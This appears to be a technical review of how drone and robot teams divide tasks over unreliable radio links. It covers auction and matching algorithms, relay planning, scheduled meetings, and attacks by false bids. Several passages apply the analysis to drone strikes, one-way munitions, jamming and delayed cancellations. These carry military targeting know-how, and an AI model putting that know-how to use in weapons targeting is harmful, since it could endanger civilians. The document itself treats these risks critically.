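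Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge (2020), in *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments*, studied a team that accepts duplicates. One machine acts as auctioneer, tells each winner what it has won and waits for an acknowledgement. If none comes, the auctioneer visits the place itself. When the award message was the one that failed, this rule prevents an orphan. When the winner received the award and only its acknowledgement failed, both go. If each message gets through with probability $p$, independently of the others, an awarded task ends up with two visitors with probability

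$$p\,(1-p).$$

The chance of a duplicate assignment is highest, at one in four, when half of all messages get through. With no communication there are no duplicates, but the auctioneer has to do every task itself.

The study compared six auctions in simulation, across the full range from perfect communication to none, and included experiments with real quadrotors. Many of the auctions performed about equally well with perfect communication but degraded in different ways as it worsened. Repeating the names of earlier winners in later rounds was an easy way to improve the multi-round auctions.

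### Duplicates and orphans in simulation

*Performance of the Asynchronous Consensus Based Bundle Algorithm in Lossy Network Environments* (Rantanen, Modares and colleagues, 2018) tested asynchronous CBBA on a simulated Wi-Fi network. The researchers ran 100 scenarios with different numbers of drones and tasks, 100 times each. The drones started inside a circle with a radius of 50 metres, so all were within range of one another, and the tasks lay within 300 metres. Drones broadcast messages without acknowledgements or automatic repeats. The researchers counted the tasks assigned to more than one drone and the number of surplus drones on those tasks.

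In a simulation by Rantanen and colleagues, redundant assignments increased with the number of drones and were more common when a smaller share of packets arrived. Adding drones made coordination worse mainly because more of them were transmitting, so more packets collided. Distance was not the main cause, nor was noise, which the simulation kept the same for every team size. They also report that some tasks could end up with no drone.

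In larger teams, drones on the lossy network eventually sent fewer messages and finished negotiating sooner. They treated silence as agreement when it was actually caused by message collisions. An operator who watched only the message traffic could have mistaken this failure for an unusually quick success. A follow-up paper, *Decentralized Task Allocation in Lossy Networks* (Rantanen, Mastronarde and colleagues, 2019), again found redundant assignments, which violated the algorithm's guarantee of a conflict-free result, and explored changes to the network to reduce them.

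These early results come from one type of network with few safeguards, but the weakness persists. In Lott and Honary's 2026 benchmark, when half the messages failed, asynchronous CBBA assigned every site exactly once in only 35 of 100 trials and kept that assignment stable in nine.

Long bundles seem to make the problem worse. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, Lott and Honary (2026) simulated 300 missions with four robots and ten sites, with and without the loss of a quarter of all messages. For asynchronous CBBA, the losses added 19.7% to the team's total travel when each robot could hold one task, and 64.7% when it could hold up to twelve. A limit of twelve tasks gave the shortest total travel with perfect links, but a limit of two was best with losses. They suggest that longer bundles leave more outdated claims unresolved.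 They didn't measure the claims themselves, but the explanation fits how CBBA works. If A misses B's winning bid for the farm, A also flies there, and the detour makes it two minutes late at the school.

Many experiments can't show orphans, the targets that no drone takes. *Experimental Comparison of Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms Under Imperfect Communication* (Nayak, Yeotikar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates duplication with a drone that visits a teammate's target after a message fails. But its simulated missions end only when drones have visited every target, so a drone eventually reaches each orphan, and the results show only the extra distance flown. A real drone may run out of battery first, and a one-way weapon that has struck its target cannot go on to another.

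### Duplicates as insurance

Some duplicates are planned. In the search for the missing hiker, sending two drones to the forest and one to the ridge gives a 67.5% chance of finding the hiker. If a lost message sends the third drone to the forest as well, the chance drops to about 61%. A planned duplicate has been chosen over the drone's other possible tasks, but an accidental one takes the drone away from those tasks without any such comparison.

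The software can tell planned double assignments from accidental ones if the planner lists a forest that needs two drones as two tasks, "forest 1" and "forest 2", and opens each to one drone. The plan is then one drone on each task, so two drones on "forest 1" are an accident even if "forest 2" has none and the total is right.

In an attack, an accidental duplicate may waste a munition needed for another target. It may also hit a scene that has changed since the first strike. Medics may have reached the wounded, survivors may be trying to surrender, or a bus may have stopped nearby. A person who approved one strike judged the scene as it was before that strike, which also matters legally. A planned second strike can include a pause and a new look at the target, but a drone with no record of the first strike has nothing to trigger that pause.

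A target that no drone takes remains a threat. If it is an air-defence radar, aircraft may fly into its range because the drones' lists show it as taken. The harm is greater when nobody knows the target was missed, since a crew that knows the radar is still working can stay away.

How a drone should respond to a missing confirmation therefore depends on the task. "If nobody confirms, go yourself" is a sensible rule for photographing a school, because a duplicate trip only wastes some battery power. In an attack, the same rule leads to a second strike when the confirmation of the first is lost.

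## Which allocation methods hold up best when the network breaks apart?

When C lost contact with B in the earlier example, both drones flew to site 2 because C's software assumed B had not bid when no bid arrived. Other methods use a calculation in place of the missing message. Either C predicts what B will do, or every drone works out the whole assignment for itself. In simulations, these methods perform best when messages fail, as long as all drones start with the same information, which they don't if only one drone has seen a task.

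### What a drone does when it hears nothing

Asynchronous CBBA (ACBBA) cannot compensate for a missing message. A drone keeps a task until it receives a better bid for it. It then releases that task and every task it added to its plan after that one, so one late message can undo most of the plan.

Performance Impact (PI) limits that damage. It compares costs instead of values. If $R(p)$ is the cost of path $p$, for example its flying time, the significance of task $j$ is what its holder would save by dropping it:

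$$w_j = R(p) - R(p \setminus j).$$

Another drone, with path $q$, takes the task over if it can insert it for less:

$$\min_n R(q \oplus_n j) - R(q) < w_j.$$

In the flood example, A needs nine minutes for the farm, the school and the clinic, and would need seven without the farm, so the farm's significance is two minutes. If adding the farm would lengthen B's route by only one minute, B takes it. A then drops only the farm and keeps the clinic, which it would have had to release under CBBA. However, B's claim still reaches A only by radio.

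Hybrid Information and Plan Consensus (HIPC) adds prediction. Each drone makes a greedy plan for itself and the teammates whose behaviour it can estimate, then keeps only its own part and announces it as a claim. If C estimates the scores of A and B correctly, it assigns site 1 to A and site 2 to B in its plan, so it flies to site 3 without receiving a bid from either. The team collects 17 points, against at most 14 in the broken-link auction. If a teammate's announced plans repeatedly differ from the predictions, the drone stops planning for that teammate but still respects its claims.

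The distributed matching-by-clone Hungarian-based algorithm (DMCHBA) assigns tasks without bids. Each drone runs its own copy of the same planning program, which uses the Hungarian method, a standard procedure for finding the best one-to-one matching. To share ten sites among four drones, the program makes three copies of each drone and adds two dummy tasks, which gives a 12-by-12 table. After the matching, it puts each drone's sites in order. In the three-drone example, this method finds the best assignment, worth 18 points. The drones still have to report their positions to keep their tables the same.

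In the decentralized genetic algorithm (DGA), each drone keeps a collection of plans for the whole team. It combines good plans, changes them at random and keeps the best results, and it adds plans it receives from teammates. When messages stop, each drone keeps improving its own collection. Because the changes are random, the drones can end up with different best plans, and each then flies its part of its own plan.

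Event-triggered messaging, which any of these methods could use, reduces how often drones transmit. Sao and colleagues prove that this does no harm, but their proof assumes a fixed, connected network with synchronized rounds, so it does not cover broken links. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* tests a different design, which completed 32,287 simulated rescues with 30% of packets lost, compared with 22,348 for a weaker CBBA variant. But the same gap between stronger and weaker variants appeared without losses, and another method, cbba-tree, did almost as well. When robots failed permanently during the mission, cbba-tree did slightly better.

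### 112,500 simulated missions

Lott and Honary compared ACBBA, PI, HIPC, DMCHBA, DGA and the single-task auction CBAA, using four robots and ten sites on an open grid. They tested each method on 500 random layouts under 25 communication conditions, which were perfect communication and eight severity levels for each of their three loss patterns. For random and burst losses, between 5% and 70% of messages failed. They ran every test of HIPC, PI and DGA twice, once to shorten the longest route and once to shorten the team's total travel, for a total of 112,500 missions.

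A separate test of 4,500 trials excluded CBAA and kept the robots still while they negotiated. An allocation counted as viable if every site appeared exactly once in the robots' combined routes, and as stable if it stayed the same through three checks and ten further rounds. Robots stopped after 500 rounds if they had not reached a stable allocation.

| Method | Viable/stable out of 100, no loss | Viable/stable out of 100, half lost | Longest route (steps) | Total travel (steps) | Messages per step | Computing time (ms) |
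|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPC | 100/100 | 100/100 | 25.1 | 67.0 | 2.61 | 53 |
| DMCHBA | 100/100 | 100/100 | 24.8 | 90.0 | 2.08 | 5 |
| ACBBA | 100/98 | 35/9 | 26.9 | 95.7 | 3.71 | 87 |
| PI | 97/70 | 18/3 | 29.1 | 105.9 | 2.48 | 166 |
| DGA | 100/100 | 5/4 | 24.5 | 67.2 | 3.38 | 1,346 |
| CBAA | – | – | 26.0 | 96.4 | 5.19 | – |

The travel and message figures are averages over the 24 imperfect conditions in the moving missions. The computing times are medians from the stationary test without losses.

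DGA has almost the worst record for agreement but the best for longest route. One reason is that the stationary robots could use a teammate's plan only after receiving every fragment of it. If a plan took four messages and half of all messages failed, the whole plan would get through about once in 16 attempts. The moving robots instead exchanged changes to individual routes and could set off without settling a complete plan. They crossed sites off and replanned as they went, which resolved many disagreements before they caused problems. The moving result is the better guide for a survey, but the stationary result matters more when the first action on a task can't be undone.

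Even the best methods made some duplicate visits. When the goal was to limit total travel, DGA averaged 1.15 duplicate visits per ten-site mission, HIPC 1.28 and PI 3.41. When the goal was a short longest route, DGA and HIPC both averaged about 1.35 and DMCHBA 1.71. DMCHBA's total travel was high partly because of these duplicates and partly because it spreads the sites evenly over the robots, which keeps the longest route short but often sends two robots into an area that one could have covered.

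Message loss also hurts PI and ACBBA more when plans are long. In their study of bundle lengths, Lott and Honary found that losing a quarter of messages added 32.7% to PI's total travel when each robot could hold one task and 78.1% when it could hold twelve. ACBBA showed a similar pattern. HIPC's total travel was still lowest with long plans, so its operators would not need a different setting for bad links.

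DMCHBA sent the fewest messages, all of them general reports such as positions, because it has no bids to send. Message loss also made some methods compute for longer. When half of messages failed, ACBBA's median time rose from 87 to 619 milliseconds and PI's from 166 milliseconds to 1.8 seconds, because the robots kept renegotiating. DGA's time fell by about half, but only because most of its attempts failed. With 50 sites and perfect links, DMCHBA needed 0.15 seconds on a laptop, HIPC 2.9 seconds and ACBBA more than five minutes. But the stationary test exaggerates ACBBA's computing time. Over a complete moving mission with 50 sites, its robots needed only about a quarter of a second of computing in total, less than DMCHBA's.

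### A site that only one drone has seen

The two perfect scores are weaker evidence of robustness to message loss than they seem, because all four robots in the stationary test received the same site list and starting positions. DMCHBA therefore sent no allocation messages, so message loss could not affect its allocation. HIPC did send messages, but its computing time stayed at 51 to 53 milliseconds regardless of the share that failed, which suggests that the robots' predictions already matched and left little to negotiate.

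The moving missions are a harder test, because lost position reports made the robots' data differ. DMCHBA's longest route grew from 22.1 steps with perfect links to 24.9 when 40% of messages failed. However, Lott and Honary exempted collision warnings from loss, so a robot could always announce the cell it was about to enter. The allocation software had no access to these warnings, but they kept the robots apart and made a blocked robot replan or set a site aside for a while. Jamming would block such warnings too, so a real team would have to fly more cautiously or accept more risk of collision.

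The site list is the more serious limitation. Suppose A, B and C all use matching, each can take one site, and only C discovers a fourth site. That site is worth 1 point if A takes it, 9 if B does and 4 if C does.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 (only C knows of it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

On C's table, the best plan sends A to site 1, B to site 4 and C to site 2, for 22 points. A and B still have the old table, which doesn't include site 4 because only C has discovered it. On that table, the best plan sends A to site 2, B to site 1 and C to site 3. Each drone follows its own result, so A and C both fly to site 2, B flies to site 1, and no drone visits sites 3 and 4. The team collects at most 15 points, fewer than the 18 it would have collected if C had not discovered site 4.

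A safer rule is to leave a new task out of the matching until the teammates confirm that it is on their lists. In the meantime, the finder can take it alone if it is worth the change. C would then fly to site 4 for 4 points, and the team would collect 19. A and B would still expect C to cover site 3, so it would go unvisited. HIPC has the same weakness to the extent that its drones rely on predictions. An auction is less likely to fail here because a drone that has heard no bid for a new site bids for it, although a drone with a full bundle might not.

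Few experiments test allocation methods on a network that breaks apart. In Lott and Honary's later study, where tasks appeared during the mission, the simulation announced each new task to every robot and lost no messages. In *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues, 2026), robots bid for groups of neighbouring tasks. Across 4,000 test layouts, the method's median result for total travel was about 97% of the best possible, against 81% to 84% for CBBA. But every robot knew every task and could communicate with every other robot, so this advantage may not hold when the network breaks apart.

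*Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Uncertainty and Communication Constraints* (Mendoza, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulates a parcel service with up to 100 drones. New orders are visible only to nearby hubs, which share information over a limited network. Each drone picks the task that adds the most value based on the information it has, including what it knows about its teammates, and doesn't try to reconstruct a team-wide plan. When links were sparse, this method completed about as many deliveries as established methods, including Hungarian matching, in less computing time.

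### Bidding while moving

Random losses reduce the number of messages that get through between drones, but a short radio range can isolate a drone for most of a mission. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, simulated a rescue area of ten by ten kilometres with a radio range of 250 metres. Ten drones made about 15 pairwise contacts per mission, and half of these lasted about 12 seconds or less. Drones that had to finish negotiating before take-off would usually have no other drone in range.

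CC-OPI is a version of PI that negotiates during the flight. A drone reconsiders its plan when a neighbour comes into or goes out of range, when it finishes a task, and at a check every 20 seconds. To keep drones from crossing the map for the same site, the software multiplies the cost of adding a task by

$$\mu = 1 + \lambda\,\bar d^{\,\gamma},$$

where $\bar d$ is the task's distance from the drone's launch point divided by the diagonal of the map, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the preference. The launch point stays fixed, so each drone has a home area even when it can't reach anybody. The software drops this penalty for a task close to its deadline that, as far as the drone knows, nobody is attending to.

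Two further rules deal with late messages. A drone that is within 50 metres of its next task, or already working on it, keeps that task whatever bids come in. Each broadcast also includes the sender's full list of finished tasks, so if one message fails, the next contact can still pass on the missed updates. Sending each change only once would not guarantee this.

The comparison included PI and CBBA in two forms. The static form negotiated once at the start and then flew the resulting plan, while the online form renegotiated in flight, as CC-OPI does. Another method gave each drone a fixed territory and used no bidding. These are the averages for ten drones and 30 tasks with tight deadlines:

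| Method | Share of reachable tasks completed | Broadcasts per completed task | Team's flying distance (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static PI | 0.60 | 4 | 76 |
| Static CBBA | 0.59 | 4 | 82 |
| Fixed territories | 0.72 | 49 | 119 |
| Online PI | 0.73 | 72 | 93 |
| Online CBBA | 0.71 | 123 | 97 |
| CC-OPI | 0.79 | 55 | 105 |

Across teams of 6 to 16 drones, CC-OPI completed about 80% of the tasks. That was 6.9 percentage points more than online PI, 9.0 more than online CBBA and about 19 more than the static versions of both. Most of the gain over the static versions came from renegotiating in flight, which alone raised PI's completion rate by about 12 points. CC-OPI needed more than ten times as many broadcasts as the static methods, and more flying. It sent fewer messages than the online auctions, but its drones flew further, partly because they went to tasks that were about to expire.

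With so few contacts, online PI's bidding did no better than territories fixed before take-off, and the two differed by only 0.1 points across all team sizes. CC-OPI's lead over both came mainly from its preference for nearby work and its exception for urgent tasks, which added 2.5 and 2.2 points in a step-by-step test. Its lock on tasks in progress added 1.2 points and cut the messages per completed task from about 100 to 52. Online CBBA, which had no such lock, reassigned tasks 660 times in a typical mission, compared with 19 for CC-OPI. Online CBBA completed slightly more tasks when 10% of messages failed, because the losses interrupted the reassignments.

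Further message losses had little effect on CC-OPI. When half of the messages between drones in range failed, its completion rate changed by half a percentage point, which is within the margin of error, and the team wasted about 7.5 more kilometres of flight.

These results depend on favourable starting conditions. Every drone knew all the initial tasks, and the simulation announced new ones to the whole team, so no drone found a task that the others didn't know about. The drones also started from scattered positions. If they all took off from one truck, their home areas would overlap and the distance penalty would no longer separate them. Liu and Zhang did not test this case.

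Duplicate assignments also did little harm in the simulation. A drone that arrives at a site where another is working, or has finished, turns away, wasting only the flight. In an attack, a second drone may be unable to see whether the first strike succeeded, or the two may arrive almost together. A one-way weapon at the end of its range may also be unable to reach another task. The 0.80 completion rate from the rescue simulation therefore can't be assumed for an attack, even with the same radios and drones.

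### Policies trained in simulation

Engineers can train a neural network by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning) instead of writing bidding rules. *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that this works over unreliable links. The robots in the study learn when to send updates to teammates and when to ask a human operator for information, and the neural network receives the age of every report as an input. With eight robots, three operators and 56 tasks, the share of task value completed on time stayed nearly the same as the chance of a missing or delayed message rose from 10% to 30%. A version that ignored which reports had arrived scored about 22 points lower.

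However, a built-in resolver stopped two robots from owning the same task. The experiment therefore excluded the failure that makes lost messages dangerous in an auction, and a real team would need a reliable way to prevent it. The comparison also didn't include an auction, so it doesn't show whether the trained policy would beat HIPC or CC-OPI.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained policy with CBBA in simulations of robot boats, where storms slow the boats down and disrupt their messages. The policy finished sooner than CBBA in all 18 combinations of task mix and team size. It also worked with 100 boats and 400 tasks, although it was trained on at most 30 boats and 150 tasks. In one of these large missions, it took an average of 87 time steps, compared with 105 for CBBA.

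A simple rule without bidding, in which each boat chose the task with the lowest cost to itself, took 94 steps in the same setting. Like the trained policy, it beat CBBA in every combination, once by only a hundredth of a step. Much of the trained policy's lead may therefore come from avoiding CBBA's rounds of messages. But slower travel also makes CBBA's cost estimates wrong, and the experiment can't separate the two effects because each storm both disrupts communication and slows the boats.

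A jammer can also change network conditions after a policy has been trained. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) tested teams of 20 to 100 robots with 20%, 40% and 60% of messages lost, but trained a separate policy for each configuration and tested it at the same loss rate. The results therefore don't show how a drone team trained at 20% loss would perform at 60%. The robots also started with assigned destinations, so the policies only had to get them there.

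## Should drones give up task time to stay in contact?

So far, tasks have determined where the drones fly, and the drones' positions have determined which of them can communicate. Drones can also fly to places where their messages get through. Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) distinguish three policies in *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*. A team can stay connected throughout, its members can separate and meet at planned times or places, or they can exchange data only when they happen to come within range. Staying connected and planning meetings both take time from tasks, so they are worthwhile only if the information exchanged changes what some drone does next.

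### Keeping the network in one piece

The limit on the number of auction rounds assumes a connected network, and a team that wants to keep one needs a warning before it splits. Engineers use a number called algebraic connectivity. To compute it, write a matrix with each drone's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for every pair with a link and 0 for every other pair. For three drones in a line, A–B–C, this gives

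$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3. The smallest is always 0, and the second smallest, written $\lambda_2$, is the algebraic connectivity, here 1. If the link between B and C fails, the eigenvalues become 0, 0 and 2, so $\lambda_2$ drops to 0. An equivalent definition explains why:

$$\lambda_2 = \min_{x \neq 0,\; \sum_i x_i = 0} \; \frac{\sum_{\text{links } ij} (x_i - x_j)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

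Each drone gets a number, chosen so that the numbers add up to zero and the differences across links are as small as possible. After the break, A and B can both have 1 and C can have −2. The only remaining link joins equal numbers, so the result is 0. On the unbroken line, some link always joins different numbers, and the best choice, 1, 0 and −1, gives 2/2 = 1.

Links can also have weights. If the link between B and C has a weight of 0.5 because it delivers only half of its messages, $\lambda_2$ is about 0.63, and with a weight of 0.1 it is about 0.15. Because $\lambda_2$ falls as the link weakens, the drones can move closer together before the network splits. But no drone can work out $\lambda_2$ only from its own links, so the team has to estimate it by exchanging messages, which is hardest when the links are weak.

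### Relay tasks in the auction

A drone that hovers between two others and passes on their messages is doing a job, and an auction can assign that job like any other. Ponda, Huber and colleagues (2010), in *Avoid communication outages in decentralized planning*, extended CBBA in this way, using drones that had little else to do. Kopeikin, Ponda and colleagues, in *Multi-UAV Network Control through Dynamic Task Allocation*, describe a later version, CBBA with Relays:

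1. The drones run CBBA as usual. The result shows where each drone plans to be, and when.
2. From these positions, the software predicts which links will exist during each task and which tasks would leave a drone cut off.
3. It creates relay tasks to close the gaps. If a site is 900 metres from the base and a link can span 300 metres, it needs two relays, at 300 and 600 metres.
4. The drones run the auction again, with the relay tasks included.
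5. If no drone takes a relay task, the software deletes it and bars the bidder from the task that depended on it. Since the list of barred tasks only grows, the process ends.

When several sites need relays, the software starts with the site that has the highest value per relay. A site worth 60 points that needs one relay comes before a site worth 90 points that needs two.

A connected network can still be too slow for the data it has to carry. Kopeikin and colleagues simulated teams of 2 to 10 drones that earned points only while their data could reach the base. The network could carry the required data 38.6% of the time on average when teams of ten planned only for connectivity, and at least 98.4% of the time when teams also planned for data rate. The researchers then flew three quadrotors outdoors with a simulated radio network. Headwinds made drones late for their tasks three times, and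 the late tasks overlapped with others and overloaded links the plan relied on.

### When two relays out of ten are worth it

Suppose ten drones each photograph six sites an hour. If two of them become relays, the team photographs 48 sites an hour instead of 60. The loss is that large only if every drone has work. If eight sites remain for ten drones, the two spare drones can relay without slowing the survey.

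What the team gets in return depends on how often one drone learns something that would change another's plan, such as that a site is already finished or a valley is full of smoke. Let $u$ be the number of such reports per hour, and suppose each one that fails to arrive wastes $w$ site visits. Compared with no contact at all, $k$ relays that would otherwise photograph $r$ sites an hour each are worth their cost if

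$$u\,w > k\,r.$$

With $w = 1$, two relays pay for themselves above 12 useful reports an hour, or one every five minutes.

Planned meetings change the comparison. Suppose they take a tenth of every drone's time, and two thirds of the reports still arrive early enough to be useful. The number of useful site visits per hour is then:

| Useful reports per hour | No contact | Planned meetings | Two relays |
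|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54 | 52 | 48 |
| 12 | 48 | 50 | 48 |
| 24 | 36 | 46 | 48 |

Under these assumptions, the team does best with no contact when there are fewer than 9 useful reports an hour, with meetings between 9 and 18, and with relays above 18. Chance encounters would add to the "no contact" column and so raise the first threshold.

Most messages don't count towards $u$, because they don't change anyone's plan. *Air-Ground Collaboration with SPOMP* (2024) describes a small test in which two robots had to reach the same goal, one after the other. The first robot tried several blocked routes, and the second used that robot's data to find the open route much faster. In larger experiments, where the robots had many goals, sharing terrain data made the team only slightly more effective. Giving each drone its own area before take-off lowers $u$ further, because fewer drones need to know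 about the same ground.

Some tasks have no value without a live link. If a rescuer has to watch a drone's video to guide it through a collapsed building, the time other drones spend as relays is part of that task, however often other news arrives.

### Meeting in a fixed order

Drones can also separate completely and still pass on all their data. Kantaros, Guo and Zavlanos (2017), in *Temporal Logic Task Planning and Intermittent Connectivity Control of Mobile Robot Networks*, divide the robots into small, overlapping teams. The members of a team exchange data when they are all at the same place, and a robot that belongs to two teams carries data from one to the other.

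No robot can attend two meetings at the same time, so teams with a shared member need different time slots. The robots work out the schedule before they set off. The number of slots it needs is at most one more than the largest number of other teams with which any team shares a member. In the paper's example, three robots form three pairs. Each pair shares a member with the two others, so three slots are enough. With A, B and C as the robots and five minutes per slot, the schedule is:

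| Minute | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Meets B | Meets A | Free |
| 10 | Meets C | Free | Meets A |
| 15 | Free | Meets C | Meets B |
| 20 | Meets B | Meets A | Free |

The cycle then continues, with A meeting C at minute 25. If A discovers a new site just after minute 5, the news reaches C at minute 10 and B at minute 15. The delay is longest if A discovers the site just after meeting C at minute 10. A next meets B at minute 20 and C at minute 25, so the news takes 15 minutes to reach both drones. The longest delay for news from B or C is also 15 minutes.

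If A and C never met and B met them alternately, one every five minutes, the longest delay would still be 15 minutes, but B would have to attend every meeting. When all three pairs take turns meeting, each drone has one slot in three free. News takes longer to spread through a larger team. If ten drones formed a ring and each met its two neighbours alternately, one every five minutes, news could take 25 minutes to reach everyone.

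These delays are less of a problem for reports than for bidding. If CBBA had to settle three contested tasks one after another, at 15 minutes each, it would take 45 minutes. Drones at a meeting can settle the nearby work more quickly by dividing it among themselves before they leave.

Kantaros and colleagues guarantee that every team meets "infinitely often", which means that another meeting always follows, but they set no deadline for it. Their proof relies on the order of the meetings, not their exact times. If B is delayed, A waits, and the 15 minutes become longer. If B has crashed, A could wait forever unless the designers set a limit.

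### Do relays confine the swarm?

Radio range limits how far a connected swarm can spread. With the 250-metre range that Liu and Zhang simulated, ten connected drones in a straight line would span at most 2.25 kilometres of a search area ten kilometres wide. Liu and Zhang reject constant connection partly for this reason and partly because it turns capable rescue drones into relays.

Ponda, Redding and colleagues (2010), in *Decentralized Planning for Complex Missions with Dynamic Communication Constraints*, made the same objection and let the network split. To prevent duplicate assignments, a control centre assigned each new task to the nearest suitable vehicle, and only the part of the network containing that vehicle could bid for it. In an indoor test with three quadrotors and three ground vehicles, the team completed 22 tasks when every vehicle could bid for every task. With the restricted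 bidding, it completed 34 and used about a third less fuel. When the centre redistributed the whole task list at every replanning, the team completed 37. Both methods need a centre with up-to-date information on all vehicles, even those that have lost contact with one another. A laboratory may provide that, but it is doubtful where the links to the centre also fail.

Planned meetings don't need such a centre. They also let drones go beyond radio range while limiting how old each drone's information can get, provided the drones meet as planned. Chance encounters offer no such limit. In a military setting, another advantage is that drones can stay silent between meetings, whereas a relay has to keep transmitting.

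The drawback is that drones must choose a meeting place before they know where their work will take them. In *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows*, Rossano, Lim and How (2026) measured this problem in simulations of three robots exploring four maps. Robots that met at fixed points usually shared more knowledge during the mission, but together they explored less because they kept turning back. Their method, MACE, makes most meetings optional. As a meeting approaches, each robot looks for a route that passes through unexplored places and still reaches the meeting point in time. If it finds none, it skips the meeting, but attendance becomes compulsory after many missed meetings.

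MACE was faster on average than both fixed meetings and chance encounters on all four maps, by up to 23%. Its average lead over chance encounters was only 1.9% and 3.1% on two maps where the robots often crossed paths anyway, because the map was small or had few main corridors. The lead was 8.9% and 10.3% on the other two, which were larger or had more alternative routes. Runs were timed until all three robots knew at least 99% of the map, which favours methods that bring robots together, so a survey team that only has to deliver its photographs at the end would gain less.

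### Trials with real radios

*Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs* (McManus, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most research on drone networks for assuming idealized radio conditions. In real flight, vibration disturbs the radios and wind pushes hovering drones out of position. A relay in its planned position can therefore still provide a worse link than the planner predicted.

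Field teams have often combined the policies. In *FlyKites*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) have robots explore and meet in pairs until one needs help from a person. Some of the robots then form a relay chain to the operator and return to exploring when the job is done. In a simulated cave, eight robots with a radio range of five metres dealt with five requests for help after an average wait of about five minutes. The average wait was about 15 minutes when the team put off all requests until it had finished exploring. When the operator stayed in one place, the team completed only 60% of the requests because it had too few robots to reach the others with a chain.

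Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with three ground robots and real short-range radios in an office of 35 by 20 metres. The robots explored the office in 107 seconds. Opening a door further away required a chain of four robots, so the operator walked closer so that three were enough. The chain was in place after 294 seconds and the work was finished after 523, so maintaining a single live link occupied all three robots for almost four minutes.

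Cladera and colleagues relied on chance contact in outdoor tests at distances of up to a kilometre. A drone mapped the area and carried data between ground robots that were out of range of one another. The messages were small. The drone's map took up about 40 kilobytes after ten minutes, and a robot's position report took up 74 bytes. But the ground robots planned their routes with a language model they had to reach over the network. This needed a standing connection, so the researchers set up additional radios as fixed relays.

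A fixed radio takes up none of the drones' task time, but someone has to put it in place. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes how a team in an underground robotics competition had its ground robots drop relay radios along the way. The radios were far too heavy for the team's drones, and the team planned the drones' missions assuming they would lose contact at any significant distance from the starting point. In the field trials in *ASAP-MO* (2025), researchers replaced 5 GHz radios with 915 MHz models, which had longer range and penetrated walls better but carried less data. The replacement makes sense for drones that only need to exchange bids and position reports, but not for those that send video.

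Drones with other work can also relay part-time. *Communication-Aware UAV Spatio-Temporal Relay Cooperation and Planning in Complex Urban Environments* (2026) proposes this for city deliveries. Its software predicts where a drone will lose contact and reroutes another delivery drone to help, as long as that drone can still complete its own delivery. The second drone takes a detour, so no drone has to relay full-time, but this only works if a suitable drone is nearby at the right moment.

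### A known time for new orders

Robots can also meet with an operator. In *FlyKites*, the operator sets the longest acceptable gap between robot visits, which was 60 seconds in the simulations. When two robots meet, they share information about when any robot last returned to the operator. If the limit is approaching, one of them returns after its next meeting. *iHERO* (2024) uses a similar limit and also lets the operator tell the robots which areas to explore first.

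The limit applies only to the first robot to receive an order, and the others receive it later. Suppose the operator waits where A and B meet, at minutes 5, 20 and 35. An order issued just after minute 5 reaches A and B at minute 20 and C at minute 25, when C meets A. The operator therefore knows in advance that C will follow its old orders for up to 20 minutes, which would be impossible to predict if the robots met by chance.

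Planned meetings also help reveal when a drone is in trouble. A drone that is out of contact between meetings may be working normally, but if B isn't there at minute 20, its absence shows that it has been delayed or destroyed, and the operator and A can reassign its tasks. If the task is an attack, a cancellation issued just after minute 5 might not reach C until minute 25, and C could attack in the meantime unless its approval expires sooner.

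## Can a false bid, a captured drone or a decoy steer the allocation?

Unlike a lost message, a false one gives a drone wrong information, which the auction treats as true. In the three-drone example, A won site 1 with a bid of 9. Suppose C, whose real score for site 1 is 5, instead announces 50 and never flies there. A and B can't know the bid is false, so both give up the site. A takes site 2 for 7 points and B takes site 3 for 3. Every list shows 50, 7 and 3, and every site has one winner, but no drone visits site 1. The team collects 10 points, fewer than the 14 that A and B would have collected if C had crashed before the auction.

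A rule that keeps the highest bid includes no check on whether that bid is true. In the version of CBAA that Lott and Honary programmed, even a message releasing a task can't erase another robot's stronger claim. In CBBA, a false bid can remain in effect after its sender leaves. In a 2021 simulation by Wang, Hudack and Mou, in *Distributed Algorithm with Resilience for Multi-Agent Task Allocation*, a malicious bidder joined at round 3, placed huge bids on all tasks and left at round 8. The team's total reward under CBBA fell to zero and stayed there.

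In the proposed alternative, every drone bids afresh for all tasks in each auction and adds at most one task at a time. Old bids disappear unless their senders repeat them, so the team recovered as soon as the drone sending false bids left. Without false bids, the method achieved almost exactly the same total reward as CBBA. But it doesn't stop a false bidder that stays, and it needs synchronized rounds, which are hard to maintain over intermittent links.

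Mirzaei and Esposito (2014), in *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols*, warn that misconfigured or malicious bidders can also keep an auction from settling by making its results oscillate. Their software checks whether a given mix of bidding rules leads to an allocation without conflicts, so designers can find some of these faults before a flight.

### Outsiders and invented teammates

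Digital signatures are the usual defence against an outsider posing as a member. Each drone signs its messages with a secret key, and its teammates check the signature. B can relay C's signed bid but can't alter it, and a time or serial number in the message exposes an old bid that somebody has recorded and resent. Published allocation methods often lack this protection. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites missing authentication as a known gap in multi-robot task allocation.

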